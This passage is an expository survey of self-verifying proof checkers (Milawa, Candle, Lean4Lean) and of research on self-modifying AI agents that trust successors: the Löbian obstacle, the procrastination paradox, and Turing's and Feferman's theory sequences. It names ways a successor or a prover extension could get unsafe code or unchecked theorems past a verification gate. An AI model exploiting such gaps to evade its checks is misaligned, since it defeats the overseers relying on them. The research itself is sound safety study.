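To show what each level gains, Davis and Myreen had the program write a proof of the same theorem for every level. The theorem is that Milawa's routine for calculating values, which might reduce "factorial of 5" to 120, is faithful to the logic. Proof sizes are in millions of memory cells, each holding one ordered pair.

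| Level | What it adds | Size of the proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic rules only | Too large to build | – |
| 2 | Rules for "or" and "not" | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 3 | Equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 1.5 hours |
| 4 | Groundwork for handling goals | 1,117 | 47 minutes |
| 5 | Keeping track of assumptions | 1,049 | 52 minutes |
| 6 | Splitting a goal into cases | 426 | 46 minutes |
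| 7 | Splitting and tidying together | 222 | 31 minutes |
| 8 | Replacing terms by equal ones, with a record of the main steps | 171 | 24 minutes |
| 9 | The same without a record | 129 | 7 minutes |
| 10 | Replacements that hold only under conditions | 58 | 8 minutes |
| 11 | All remaining methods | 27 | 3 minutes |

The Level 1 attempt failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. The proof shrinks by a factor of about 300 from Level 2 to Level 11.

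A computer can also make mistakes, so Davis checked the whole series on four machines with several implementations of Lisp. Successful runs took between 19 hours and 13 days. Some implementations crashed or ran out of memory, but none rejected a proof.

### A soundness proof down to the machine code

Davis gave an ordinary written argument that the logic is sound, and left readers to inspect the kernel and trust the Lisp system underneath. Davis and Myreen replaced most of this with a formal proof in another theorem prover, HOL4. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's code follows the logic, and that Jitawa, a Lisp system they wrote for the purpose, runs the code correctly. Jitawa includes 8,200 lines of verified machine code.

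The second of these proofs covers the switch command. Davis and Myreen show that any function serving as the current checker accepts only sentences provable in Milawa's logic. The fidelity claim alone doesn't establish this, because it describes the new checker as a mathematical function, while the kernel runs compiled code. If the two differed, the kernel could accept a bad checker despite a valid fidelity proof. The kernel therefore passes each new definition to Lisp unchanged and prevents users from redefining the kernel's own functions.

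In their final theorem, Davis and Myreen prove that for any input, Milawa on Jitawa either stops with an error message or reports as theorems only sentences that are true in the intended interpretation of its logic. A program that always stopped with an error would satisfy this too. To rule that out, they ran Milawa through all eleven levels on Jitawa, which took five days.

Milawa could not have proved its own soundness, by Gödel's second theorem. HOL4 can do it because its logic is stronger. But then HOL4's own axioms and code must be right, and Davis and Myreen list these and several other things that a skeptic could still doubt:

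- HOL4, the software it runs on, and the computer that checked the proof
- their mathematical model of the processor, and whether a real processor behaves like it
- the operating system, which handles input and output and keeps other programs from interfering
- the definitions in the theorem, such as the definition of a true sentence of Milawa's logic

Jitawa also depends on about 400 lines of unverified code that set up memory before the verified part starts.

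The work uncovered two minor bugs, though neither seemed able to produce a false theorem. One was an omission in a table of functions, and the other let the kernel accept definitions with malformed lists of inputs. Both were in Davis's dissertation as well as in the code, and many careful readers had missed them. This counts against relying on inspection alone, even for a program as short as Milawa's kernel.

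### Candle and Lean4Lean

When Davis and Myreen finished, they expected a similar proof for a mainstream prover to be much harder. *Candle*, by Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar, later gave one for a copy of HOL Light, a well-known prover for higher-order logic. HOL Light doesn't replace its checker, a kernel of only about 400 lines that every proof-finding program must use for each basic step.

Candle runs on the programming language CakeML. Kumar (2016) had already verified CakeML's compiler and a kernel for higher-order logic designed to run on the language. The final theorem covers all of Candle, down to the machine code, and guarantees that every fact Candle exports is valid in higher-order logic.

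Abrahamsson and colleagues also did this proof in HOL4. HOL4 implements higher-order logic itself, so it is no stronger than the logic being proved sound, as it was in Milawa's case. By Gödel's theorem, a proof that the full logic is sound therefore needs some extra assumption. John Harrison had met the same limit in earlier work on HOL Light, which Davis and Myreen describe. He proved the full logic consistent by adding an axiom, and without it he could prove only a weakened version consistent.

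Lean is both a theorem prover and a programming language, and its official proof checker, the kernel, is written in C++. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second checker, written in Lean. It checked Mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics, in 59 minutes, compared with 45 minutes for the official kernel. Because the new checker is a Lean program, people can use Lean to prove theorems about it, as Davis used Milawa to prove theorems about Milawa's checkers.

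Much of that proof was still missing in 2024. Carneiro had proved some basic properties of Lean's rules, but others that the checker's correctness depends on were still conjectures. One was that an expression has essentially only one type, which Carneiro had published a proof of in 2019 before finding an error in it. Gödel's theorem rules out a complete proof of Lean's soundness inside Lean. The long-term aim is to prove that the checker follows Lean's rules faithfully, and that those rules are consistent if a standard set theory with some additional axioms is consistent.

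The history of Lean's kernel shows what can go wrong when a checker changes without such proofs. Users reported no soundness bugs in Lean 3's kernel during its entire release history. For Lean 4, the developers extended the kernel, largely to make it faster, with features such as built-in arithmetic for large numbers, and they introduced some soundness bugs in the process. The redesign also left Lean without its old independent checkers, and the earlier soundness proof no longer applied directly. Milawa made similar gains in speed through its levels, but each level had to come with a proof.

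A second checker helps most when it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Lean4Lean closely follows the official kernel's C++ code, and Carneiro reports that most of the bugs and oddities he found while formalizing it occur in both. Lean4Lean is therefore useful for studying the official kernel, but it is a weaker safeguard than a checker written from scratch in another language.

Even a perfect kernel can catch errors only in the proofs it checks. Lean lets users write programs that extend the prover, and Carneiro notes that a malicious or faulty program can add a theorem to Lean's records without the kernel checking it. A separate tool catches this by running everything in a finished project through the kernel again.

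### What the switches cannot add

Everything that Level 11 accepts also has a Level 1 proof from the same axioms and definitions. The higher levels made it practical to check proofs that no available computer could have handled at Level 1, but they add no theorems that Level 1 could not prove in principle.

When a user defines a function in Milawa, the definition becomes a new axiom. Some definitions would make the logic contradictory. For example, f(x) = 1 + f(x) would conflict with the fact, which Milawa can prove, that no number a equals 1 + a. The kernel therefore requires a proof that each recursive function always finishes, and Davis and Myreen proved in HOL4 that definitions that pass this test keep the system sound.

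The switch command offers no way to adopt a stronger axiom. Let C be the sentence "the first checker accepts no proof of 0 = 1". C is true, and HOL4 can prove it. Suppose a new checker accepts C as an axiom. Milawa can prove that the new checker accepts C, so if Milawa could also prove the fidelity claim, it could prove that C has a Level 1 proof. Milawa's logic has enough arithmetic to carry out the argument for Gödel's second theorem, so it can prove that if C has a Level 1 proof, then so does 0 = 1. Milawa could therefore prove that its first checker accepts a proof of 0 = 1, which is false. Because Milawa is sound, the fidelity claim has no proof, and the kernel rejects the switch.

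## Tiling agents: trusting a successor that reasons in the same axioms

Milawa can install a new proof checker without a proof that everything the checker accepts is true. An agent that puts a successor in charge of a water tank seems to need such a proof, because the successor will open and close valves based on what it proves. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A "tiling" agent approves building a very similar agent, which approves building another, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

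A parent can't approve a smarter successor by predicting its actions, because an agent that could predict them all in detail would already be as smart. The parent has to rely on something general about how the successor makes decisions. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model, it relies on the fact that the successor acts only on proofs. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call reliable reasoning about smarter successors "Vingean reflection" in a 2015 paper, which MIRI presents in *New report*.

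### The step that needs soundness

An agent in this model has a goal, a formal system T and a set of possible actions. G stands for "the goal is reached or things stay undisturbed". The agent takes an action only if it has proved in T that doing so will make G true. For a tank controller, G might be "the level never exceeds 10".

One possible action is to build a successor with the same goal, the same system T and the same rule for acting. The parent then has to prove in T that building the successor leads to G. The obvious argument goes like this:

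1. The parent reads the successor's code and proves that if the successor takes an action b, then T proves "if the successor takes b, then G".
2. What T proves is true. So if the successor takes b, it is true that "if the successor takes b, then G".
3. Therefore, if the successor takes b, then G.
4. This holds for every action b, so whatever the successor does, G holds, and the parent may build it.

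Step 2 uses the soundness schema, "if T proves P, then P", where P is "if the successor takes b, then G". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if T already proves P. Because of this limit, known as the Löbian obstacle, the parent would need a separate proof of P for every action the successor might take, even though it built the successor to take over that work.

The obstacle makes an agent too cautious rather than unsafe. A tank controller that can't approve a successor keeps its old code, and the level stays at or below 10, but the controller will reject even a copy of itself with one faster subroutine.

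*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes the same thing happening in a model with expected utilities. The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests something better. Each suggestion must come with a proof that its expected utility is at least that of the fallback. If the proof is invalid, the agent takes the fallback.

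Fallenstein and Soares show that such an agent can approve a successor of the same design if T contains the soundness schema for the successor's system. But if both use the same system, Löb's theorem leads to the absurd result that T proves every action open to the successor is at least as good as its fallback.

A Gödel machine is nearly the same kind of agent, except that its fallback is to carry on as a Gödel machine. Fallenstein and Soares point out that this creates a further difficulty, because the machine must prove that switching is strictly better than carrying on. It can't prove that its axioms are consistent, so it can't rule out that carrying on would lead it to accept a proof based on a contradiction. Such a proof could happen to install the best possible program, in which case no switch would be strictly better than carrying on.

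### A ladder with a bottom

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker system. Let T+1 be T together with the soundness schema for T. Löb's theorem allows this because the new axioms concern proofs in T, not proofs in T+1. If T is sound, so is T+1. A parent that uses T+1 can carry out step 2 for a successor that uses T.

T+2 adds the soundness schema for T+1 in the same way, and so on. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent that starts seven levels above ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. After rewriting itself seven times, it reaches ZFC and can't justify another rewrite by this argument.

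The system T+ω combines all of these by including the soundness schema for every T+n. A parent that uses T+ω can approve a successor that uses T+n for any finite n, even a million. But it has to choose some n, and each later handover lowers the level until it reaches zero. T+(ω+1) adds the soundness schema for T+ω, which allows one more handover. The hierarchy continues through larger ordinals, which extend the counting numbers beyond the finite, but every chain of this kind still ends because no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever.

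Each successor must also have a weaker system than its parent, which is an odd requirement for self-improvement. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* similarly argues that an agent that naively models its successor can't rule out a bad decision unless the successor is in some sense less intelligent.

An engineer might be satisfied with a large enough number of levels, since a billion levels at one rewrite per second would last almost 32 years. An anonymous reviewer made a similar suggestion when the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, was evaluating MIRI's work. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, agrees that this helps in a sense but says that MIRI doesn't plan to run such agents and studies them because the best available models of abstract reasoning break down when applied to self-referential reasoning. The reviewer still has a point if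 the goal is only a long chain of rewrites, because all billion levels are sound if T is.

A full solution would meet four conditions. The chain of agents could continue without limit. Every agent's system would be at least as strong as some fixed system, such as Peano arithmetic. The systems would prove only true sentences, and the agents would get their work done. The ladder fails only the first condition, but attempts to meet that condition can easily violate the last.

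### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. It can press the button now or do nothing, in which case it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step. The agent reasons:

1. Suppose I don't press the button now.
2. At the next step, I will either press it or have a proof that it will get pressed later anyway.
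3. What I prove is true, so the button gets pressed in either case.
4. Therefore, I don't need to press it now.

The agent reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button. If T contained its own soundness schema, the agent could turn this argument into a formal proof. The informal version requires only that the agent trust its later reasoning enough, and Fallenstein and Soares report that it also causes a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs to fail.

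They conclude that the Löbian obstacle has an advantage. An agent that reasons in ZFC can't carry out step 3, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. Anyone who removes the obstacle must avoid bringing the paradox back. *The Self-Improvement Problem* similarly describes the aim of this research as reasoning about successors without falling into inconsistency or conservatism.

*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* includes the objection that the paradox arises only in an endless chain, where each agent leaves the button to its successor and none ever presses it. In a finite universe, or if the first agent builds a countdown into its successors, some agent eventually has to press the button. This seems right, because a deadline turns "the button gets pressed" into a never-claim (the deadline never passes with the button unpressed), and the last agent before the deadline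 has no successor to rely on. But many tasks have no natural deadline, and an agent might reasonably want successors for as long as it runs.

### Theories for an endless chain

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper contains two technical ways to make the chain endless. Herreshoff devised the first, now called Marcello's Waterfall after his first name. In outline, agent number n uses a system Tₙ, which consists of Peano arithmetic and an extra assumption about ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory:

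if none of the first n candidate proofs derives a contradiction from ZF, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true

Agent n can check the first n candidates by computer. If it finds no contradiction, it can trust agent n + 1, which can do the same for agent n + 2.

Suppose candidate 5,000 did derive a contradiction from ZF. Then agent 5,000 couldn't use its extra assumption and couldn't trust any successor. Agent 4,999 could trust only agent 5,000, and so on, so the agents would be on an ordinary ladder. If ZF is consistent, the extra assumptions don't lead to a contradiction, because ZF can't prove that no such candidate exists.

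They do lead to a falsehood, however. If ZF is consistent, the ladder has no bottom, and an argument like the one for Gödel's second theorem then derives a contradiction from any of the systems. Each Tₙ therefore proves that the ladder has a bottom, so each agent believes that ZF is inconsistent, which almost all mathematicians think is false.

The false belief doesn't undermine proofs that something will never happen, because Tₙ is still consistent. But an agent that wants the button pressed can put it off, because it falsely believes that the ladder ends in an agent that has no successor to trust and so must press the button itself.

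Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of systems that prove only true sentences, in which Tₙ contains the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁ only where P is a claim that something never happens. This is enough for a parent to conclude that no successor will let the tank's level exceed 10. But the parent can't hand over the task of refilling the tank at some unspecified time.

Fallenstein and Soares extend this method to some agents that maximize reward. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and the steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, all the steps after the tenth can add at most 1/1,024 in total. The claim that one action is at least as good as another then becomes a claim about every finite number of steps, and a computer can check it for any given number if the rewards and weights are computable. A goal that doesn't lose value with delay, such as pressing the button at some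 point, doesn't fit this form.

### Safe for kappa steps

The second method in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper is parametric polymorphism, which Fallenstein devised. It lets every agent use the same system. The language of T gets an extra symbol, κ (kappa), for a whole number that the axioms leave unspecified. For every statement P(κ), there is an axiom:

if κ is greater than 0 and T proves P(κ), then P(κ − 1)

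The axioms are true for every value of κ. If κ is 0, they assume nothing. If κ is 1, they are true because what T proves holds when κ is 0, and the same argument works for each larger value in turn. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because a proof of P(κ) yields only P(κ − 1).

Suppose each tank controller acts only if it has proved that the level will stay at or below 10 for the next κ steps. A parent controller considers handing control to a successor after one step. The successor will have a proof that its actions are safe for κ steps, but the parent can conclude only that they are safe for κ − 1. The parent checks the first step itself, which gives it the κ steps its rule requires. The successor can use the same argument for its own successor, so the chain can continue indefinitely.

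From the first agent's perspective, κ drops by one at each handover. If κ were 1,000, the first agent would have no guarantee about step 1,001. People outside the system know that the proof holds for every value of κ, so they can conclude that the level never exceeds 10. The agents can't draw this conclusion in T without running into Löb's theorem again.

The method also gets the button pressed. An agent that has to prove "the button gets pressed within κ steps" must allow for κ being 0, so it can't leave the task to a successor. But it also can't prove that it will finish a job that takes 50 steps, because κ might be 10. The method meets the four demands for goals like "nothing goes wrong for κ steps", but it is awkward for goals that take time to achieve. *Vingean Reflection*, a separate discussion of open problems, says that this method and a modified version of the waterfall both solve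 the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, but it still lists an agent's trust in other reasoners in its environment as an open concern.

### A self-replacing operating system in higher-order logic

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) says that researchers who study only the theory may misjudge where the engineering difficulties lie. To find out where they lie, Fallenstein and Kumar (*Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, 2015) implemented a related method in HOL4, the prover that Davis and Myreen used to verify Milawa.

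Fallenstein and Kumar work with two copies of higher-order logic. The outer one is HOL4's own logic, and the inner one is a description of that logic inside HOL4. Kumar and others had already proved that anything provable in the inner logic is true in every model of it, meaning every way of interpreting its symbols that makes its axioms true. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that constructs a model in which a given sentence means the same as it does in the outer logic. If the sentence is provable in the inner logic, it is true in this model, and therefore true in the outer logic.

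Because of Gödel's theorem, this takes an extra assumption, as it did for Candle. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountable size that one can't reach by taking all subsets of a smaller set or by joining a smaller number of smaller sets. Set theorists often study this assumption, but the usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, can't prove it.

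One example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version. If every version keeps the same update mechanism, it is enough to establish once that that mechanism's proof checker is sound. An update that also changes the update mechanism is harder. The first version then has to trust proofs about the second, and those proofs may depend on trusting proofs about the third.

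One inaccessible cardinal isn't enough for this, because the proofs in the inner logic can't assume that it exists. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore use a whole series of them. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Let L(t) mean that there are t inaccessible cardinals, one above another. Every new version v must come with a proof of this sentence:

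for every t, if L(t), then Safe(t, v)

Because this proof exists, the outer logic proves that for every t, if L(t + 1), then Safe(t, v). This conclusion assumes one more cardinal than the proof did. But if the first version behaves safely until it installs v, then it is safe for t + 1 updates whenever v is safe for t. So L(t + 1) implies that the first version is safe for t + 1 updates. This has the same form as the requirement on v, so later versions can use the same argument.

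Covering any number of updates requires assuming L(t) for every t. Assuming that a Mahlo cardinal exists would be enough, but that is much stronger than assuming a single inaccessible cardinal, and it is a lot to assume just to prove that a file is never overwritten. A never-claim proved from this assumption is still true if it causes no contradiction, and few set theorists expect one.

The automation takes about 1,800 lines of code, supported by about 1,000 lines of proof scripts. MIRI reports that the most important unforeseen difficulty came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one definition apply to many types of object. One reviewer for the Open Philanthropy Project noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried the method on any self-updating program, and apparently had no program inside HOL that could check the proofs. Soares agreed in 2016 and reported slow progress on the next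 stage, because HOL itself needed further development.

Fallenstein and Kumar also suggest using the method for an extensible prover like Milawa. A new checker would then need a proof of soundness instead of a fidelity claim, so it might prove things the old one couldn't.

### Acting on what is assertible

In Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, the agent gives up the step from "T proves P" to "P" and changes its rule for acting instead. Weaver starts with four situations, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. In each of them, the agent may act once it has proved A, and it seems entitled to act but can't:

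- An assistant that reasons in T reports that it has proved A. The agent can't conclude A until it has checked the assistant's proof line by line.
- The agent has a short proof that T proves A, but the proof of A itself is astronomically long.
- A has the form "for every n, B(n)". The agent knows that T proves B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on, but can't conclude that B(n) holds for every n.
- The agent has proved "either A is true, or T proves A", but it doesn't know which.

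Weaver adds a predicate, "assertible", which applies to a sentence if there is a perfect rational justification for it. The system can infer "A is assertible" from A, but it has no general principle for inferring A from "A is assertible". It can prove that all its own theorems are assertible by induction on the length of the proof, since the axioms are assertible and every inference from assertible sentences yields an assertible sentence.

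The agent then gets a new rule that "A is assertible" permits any action A would permit. This resolves all four cases. For example, when the assistant reports a proof of A, the agent concludes that A is assertible and acts.

Weaver has to leave out the principle "if A is assertible, then A" because it would lead to a contradiction. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L is true, then it is assertible, which contradicts L, so L is false. But by the principle, L's falsehood would imply that L is not assertible, which is L itself. Weaver also gives up the law of excluded middle for sentences about assertibility, so the system can't assume that every sentence is either assertible or not.

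The new rule makes the agent more dependent on its axioms, because consistency is no longer enough to rule out unsafe actions. Weaver proves that if the original system is sound, the extended one never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. But suppose the original system is Peano arithmetic with the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". This system is consistent, yet its extension proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, although it doesn't prove 0 = 1. Every sentence is then assertible, so a tank controller with Weaver's rule could open the inlet above a full tank. Under the ordinary rule, consistency would have been enough to prevent this.

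Weaver considers it much harder to give a successor permission to act on its own than to use an assistant's proofs. For the successor case, he introduces symbols κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each exactly one more than the next. The first agent must prove its goal with κ₁ layers of "it is assertible that" in front of it, and the second must prove its goal with κ₂ layers. When the parent relies on its successor's proof, it can conclude only that what the successor proved is assertible, which adds one layer. Since κ₂ + 1 is κ₁, the result is exactly what the parent's own rule requires. Each successor's standard therefore looks stricter than its parent's, because a claim with fewer layers is stronger. A sequence of ordinary whole numbers can't decrease forever, so the symbols can't all stand for such numbers at once. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number, and doubts that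 the problem has a more standard solution unless one changes it in some basic way.

### Giving up introspection

Löb's theorem depends on a few conditions, and it may be possible to drop one of them. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, tries this for logics of knowledge and belief, which philosophers and game theorists use to model rational agents. One condition corresponds to positive introspection, the principle that if an agent believes P, it also believes that it believes P. Many standard logics include or imply it. Ahrenbach shows that several of them become contradictory if the agent can also form self-referential sentences.

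Ahrenbach's two replacement logics don't include positive introspection. In one of them, an agent believes P only if it considers it possible that it knows P, but it doesn't have to believe that all its beliefs amount to knowledge. Löb's argument then fails. Ahrenbach finds this modesty more realistic for agents with limited information.

But the logics still have trouble with self-reference. They keep the principle that whatever an agent knows is true, and the rule that an agent knows every theorem. Let S be the sentence "the agent does not know S". If the agent knew S, S would be true, and the agent wouldn't know it. So the agent doesn't know S. This proves S, so by the rule the agent knows S, which is a contradiction. Philosophers call this the knower paradox. It doesn't use positive introspection, so Ahrenbach would have to give up something else as well to avoid it, at least for knowledge.

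A theorem prover can't drop introspection, because the arithmetic in T implies it. Ahrenbach's approach may suit agents with uncertain beliefs, but it doesn't work for a gate that accepts only formal proofs.

### Does the obstacle matter for real systems?

Two of the Open Philanthropy Project's reviewers doubted the obstacle would matter in practice. One expected agents to reason by rules of thumb and use logic only where it helps. The other thought the obstacle would probably disappear for probabilistic reasoners that judge their own reliability by the kinds of evidence people use.

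Soares accepts much of this. He writes that practical advanced AI will almost certainly not be based on logic, that people will most likely be unable to prove strong claims about it, and that building real systems out of such theorem provers is "in no way the goal". Fallenstein and Soares likewise call it unrealistic to assume that an agent reasons about its environment through formal logic. They defend the model because formal logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and a self-improving system might use it wherever it needs very high confidence in its next version. They also expect similar problems of self-reference in systems that don't use proofs. Soares adds that a rule of thumb probably won't work very well if it approximates a method that doesn't work.

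People trust their future reasoning without falling into contradiction, which supports the reviewers. But they rely on past experience, and they are sometimes wrong. A system that tests each successor and keeps the ones that do well can ignore Löb's theorem in the same way, but it has no guarantee. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the obstacle as ruling out full certification of a successor, and avoids it by accepting approximate trust over a limited period.

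## Turing's and Feferman's sequences: adopting stronger axioms

Milawa does not accept any axiom that goes beyond its old ones, and an agent on the ladder of soundness schemas can approve only successors with weaker systems. But to improve, a system may need stronger axioms than it started with.

Every old proof remains valid after an axiom is added, so no theorems are lost. If a water-tank controller's gate could prove that some code keeps the level at or below 10, it still can. The danger is code that the old gate would have refused and the new one accepts.

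### Why consistency is enough for a never-claim

Suppose the gate replaces its system T with a system U, which has new axioms but still contains basic arithmetic. If U is consistent, every never-claim it proves about a computable model of the tank is true, because if the model tank ever overflowed, U could prove that by calculation and would contradict itself. This holds even if T can't prove the claim and even if U's new mathematical axioms are false. A false axiom about the physical world, such as "the valve never leaks", can still do harm. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023) note in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* that even a very weak arithmetic can prove that a theory is consistent exactly when all the never-claims it proves are true.

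Even an inconsistent system may be good enough for a while. *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer, 2022) discusses "almost-consistent" theories, whose only proofs of a contradiction are too long for anyone to write down. Suppose the shortest proof of a contradiction in U takes 10³⁰ lines, and U proves in a million lines that the tank never overflows. A calculation in U showing an overflow would contradict that result, so it must take at least about 10³⁰ lines. If each one-second step of the tank takes a thousand lines to calculate, any overflow is at least about 10²⁷ seconds away, far longer than the age of the universe.

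### A consistent system that makes false promises

Let T* be T with the added axiom "T is inconsistent". If T is consistent, the new axiom is false, but T can't refute it, so T* is also consistent, as in the earlier example with Peano arithmetic.

Checking numbers one by one never exposes the mistake. For each number n, T* proves that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in T, yet it also proves that some number does. Logicians call such a theory ω-inconsistent.

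A gate that uses T* to check that water will eventually flow would therefore accept a controller that opens the inlet only when it finds a contradiction in T. If the gate required water within sixty steps, it would reject this controller, because T* can prove, by computing those steps, that the inlet stays closed.

T* can also make a gate too strict. For example, a controller might hold the level at 5 and flood the tank only if it finds a contradiction in T. This controller is safe, but T* proves that it will cause a flood, so the gate rejects it.

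### Harmless and substantive additions

A stronger system is a conservative extension of a weaker one, for a given kind of sentence, if it proves no new sentences of that kind. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives the example of ACA₀, which adds axioms about sets of numbers to Peano arithmetic. Any structure that satisfies Peano arithmetic can be made to satisfy ACA₀ by adding all the sets definable in it, without changing its numbers. If Peano arithmetic can't prove a sentence about numbers, that sentence is false in some structure for Peano arithmetic. It stays false when the sets are added, so ACA₀ can't prove it either.

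A more surprising case is the continuum hypothesis, which states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. If ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute the hypothesis. Kurt Gödel showed that every universe of sets satisfying ZFC contains a smaller one, the constructible universe, in which the hypothesis holds and the whole numbers are the same. What a program does depends only on the whole numbers, so any fact about a program that follows from ZFC with the hypothesis also follows from ZFC alone. Paul Cohen later showed how to enlarge the universe so that the hypothesis fails, again without changing the whole numbers. A gate that adopts the hypothesis and a gate that adopts its negation would therefore accept the same code, given enough time to find the proofs, whether the requirement is to refill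 the tank or never to overfill it.

Large-cardinal axioms have consequences for programs. If a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, as Fallenstein and Kumar assumed for their self-replacing operating system, then ZFC is consistent. Suppose a controller holds the level at 5 and would flood the tank only if it found a contradiction in ZFC. ZFC can't prove that this controller is safe, but ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal can, so adopting the axiom allows the gate to accept the controller. The controller is safe if the stronger system is consistent, but if that system is inconsistent, the gate may accept any code.

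T can't prove that a stronger system is consistent, since this would imply T's own consistency. A gate might instead require a proof of relative consistency, which shows that if T is consistent, then T with the new axiom is too. The continuum hypothesis passes this test over ZFC. The test protects never-claims, but the false axiom "T is inconsistent" also passes, because T has enough arithmetic to prove that adding it preserves consistency. The true axiom "T is consistent" fails, because if T could prove its relative consistency, then T with this axiom would prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. The gate must also test each addition against all its current axioms, because the continuum hypothesis and its negation each pass when added to ZFC alone.

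### Turing's sequence of theories

Turing, in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), asked how much one could prove by repeatedly adopting true but unprovable axioms. In a simple version of his sequence, T₀ is Peano arithmetic, T₁ adds "T₀ is consistent", T₂ adds "T₁ is consistent", and so on. T_ω combines all of these, and T_ω+1 adds "T_ω is consistent". The ladder of agents has the same structure, but each level adds a soundness schema instead of a single consistency statement.

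Turing divided mathematical reasoning into intuition, which makes spontaneous judgments, and ingenuity, which arranges steps so that little intuition is needed. Gödel had shown that no formal system can eliminate intuition entirely. Turing hoped that intuition would be needed only to judge whether an expression really stands for an ordinal, one of the numbers that index the sequence, and that everything else would be mechanical.

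His completeness theorem seems to show that this works for never-claims, because for every true never-claim, some version of T_ω+1 proves it. T_ω+1 has different versions because a sentence about T_ω has to describe infinitely many axioms finitely, for example with a program that lists T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. Such a program is a notation for the ordinal ω. Different programs can produce the same list, but the statements that their lists are consistent may differ in strength.

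The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* gives a short proof. Let C be the claim that the tank's level never exceeds 10. The proof uses a program that calculates the level up to step n, for each n in turn. As long as the program finds no overflow, it lists Tₙ. If it finds one, from then on it instead lists the theory made up of everything the program lists, plus the statement that all of it is consistent. A program can refer to its own code this way, as the Gödel machine does. Let L be the theory that combines everything the program lists.

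1. If C is false, L includes a theory that asserts L's consistency. L then proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.
2. So if L is consistent, C is true. Peano arithmetic can carry out this argument.
3. L with the added axiom "L is consistent" therefore proves C.

If C is true, the program lists only T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. L is then T_ω, and the theory in step 3 is a version of T_ω+1.

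However, the theory in step 3 proves C even if C is false, because the theory is then inconsistent. To know that the program is a correct notation for ω, one must already know that the tank never overflows. Turing called the theorem "of no value" for this reason. He wrote that the method would yield a proof of Fermat's last theorem if that theorem is true, but that choosing the notation would amount to assuming it.

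The trick doesn't require the infinite sequence. One can describe the axioms of Peano arithmetic as "the usual ones, plus 0 = 1 if the tank ever overflows". If the tank never overflows, this description picks out exactly the usual axioms. But the statement that the axioms under this description are consistent implies that the tank never overflows. If a gate lets a successor add "my axioms are consistent" and choose how to describe those axioms, the successor could get approval for any controller, including one that lets the tank overflow. The gate must therefore require a plain description, such as a fixed list of axioms and schemas.

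For ordinals, it is harder to say what counts as plain. Turing proved that no mechanical method can recognize all and only the correct notations. He also showed that, for almost any reasonable system of notations, a sequence can't both be complete and have theorems that depend only on the ordinal, not its notation.

### Feferman's stronger sequence

Turing also wanted to prove always-eventually claims, such as "every request for water eventually succeeds". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that adding soundness schemas instead of consistency statements is not enough for this. Each instance of the schema for a theory T has the form "if T proves P, then P". If T proves P, then T already proves the instance. If it doesn't, the instance follows from the true never-claim "no number codes a proof of P in T". Every theorem in the sequence therefore follows from Peano arithmetic plus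 all true never-claims, but some true always-eventually claims do not.

In 1962 Solomon Feferman used a stronger addition called uniform reflection, the principle that for every n, if T proves P(n), then P(n) holds. Suppose that for each request, T has a separate proof that it succeeds, and the new system can show that all these proofs exist. With uniform reflection, the new system can conclude that every request succeeds. The ordinary schema doesn't allow this step because it covers only one sentence at a time.

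Feferman proved that every true sentence of arithmetic has a proof in such a sequence at some stage before the ordinal ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Pakhomov and colleagues found exact bounds for sequences that can run along any computable ordering that Peano arithmetic can verify to be an ordering. Always-eventually claims need at most ω + 1 stages, and some need that many. One of their proofs assigns each sentence an ordering that has no infinite descending sequence if and only if the sentence is true. Uniform reflection along this ordering then proves the sentence. But again, one would have to know that the sentence is true to know that the ordering is suitable.

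Going through the ordinals without such knowledge may not help. Feferman and Clifford Spector showed that a sequence can iterate uniform reflection through every ordinal that has a notation and still miss some true never-claim (*Consistency of formal systems*, a mailing-list post). Some routes through the notations reach every truth of arithmetic, but according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), no such route has even a Σ¹₁ definition, which can describe far more than any program can compute.

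### Does accepting a theory commit one to its soundness?

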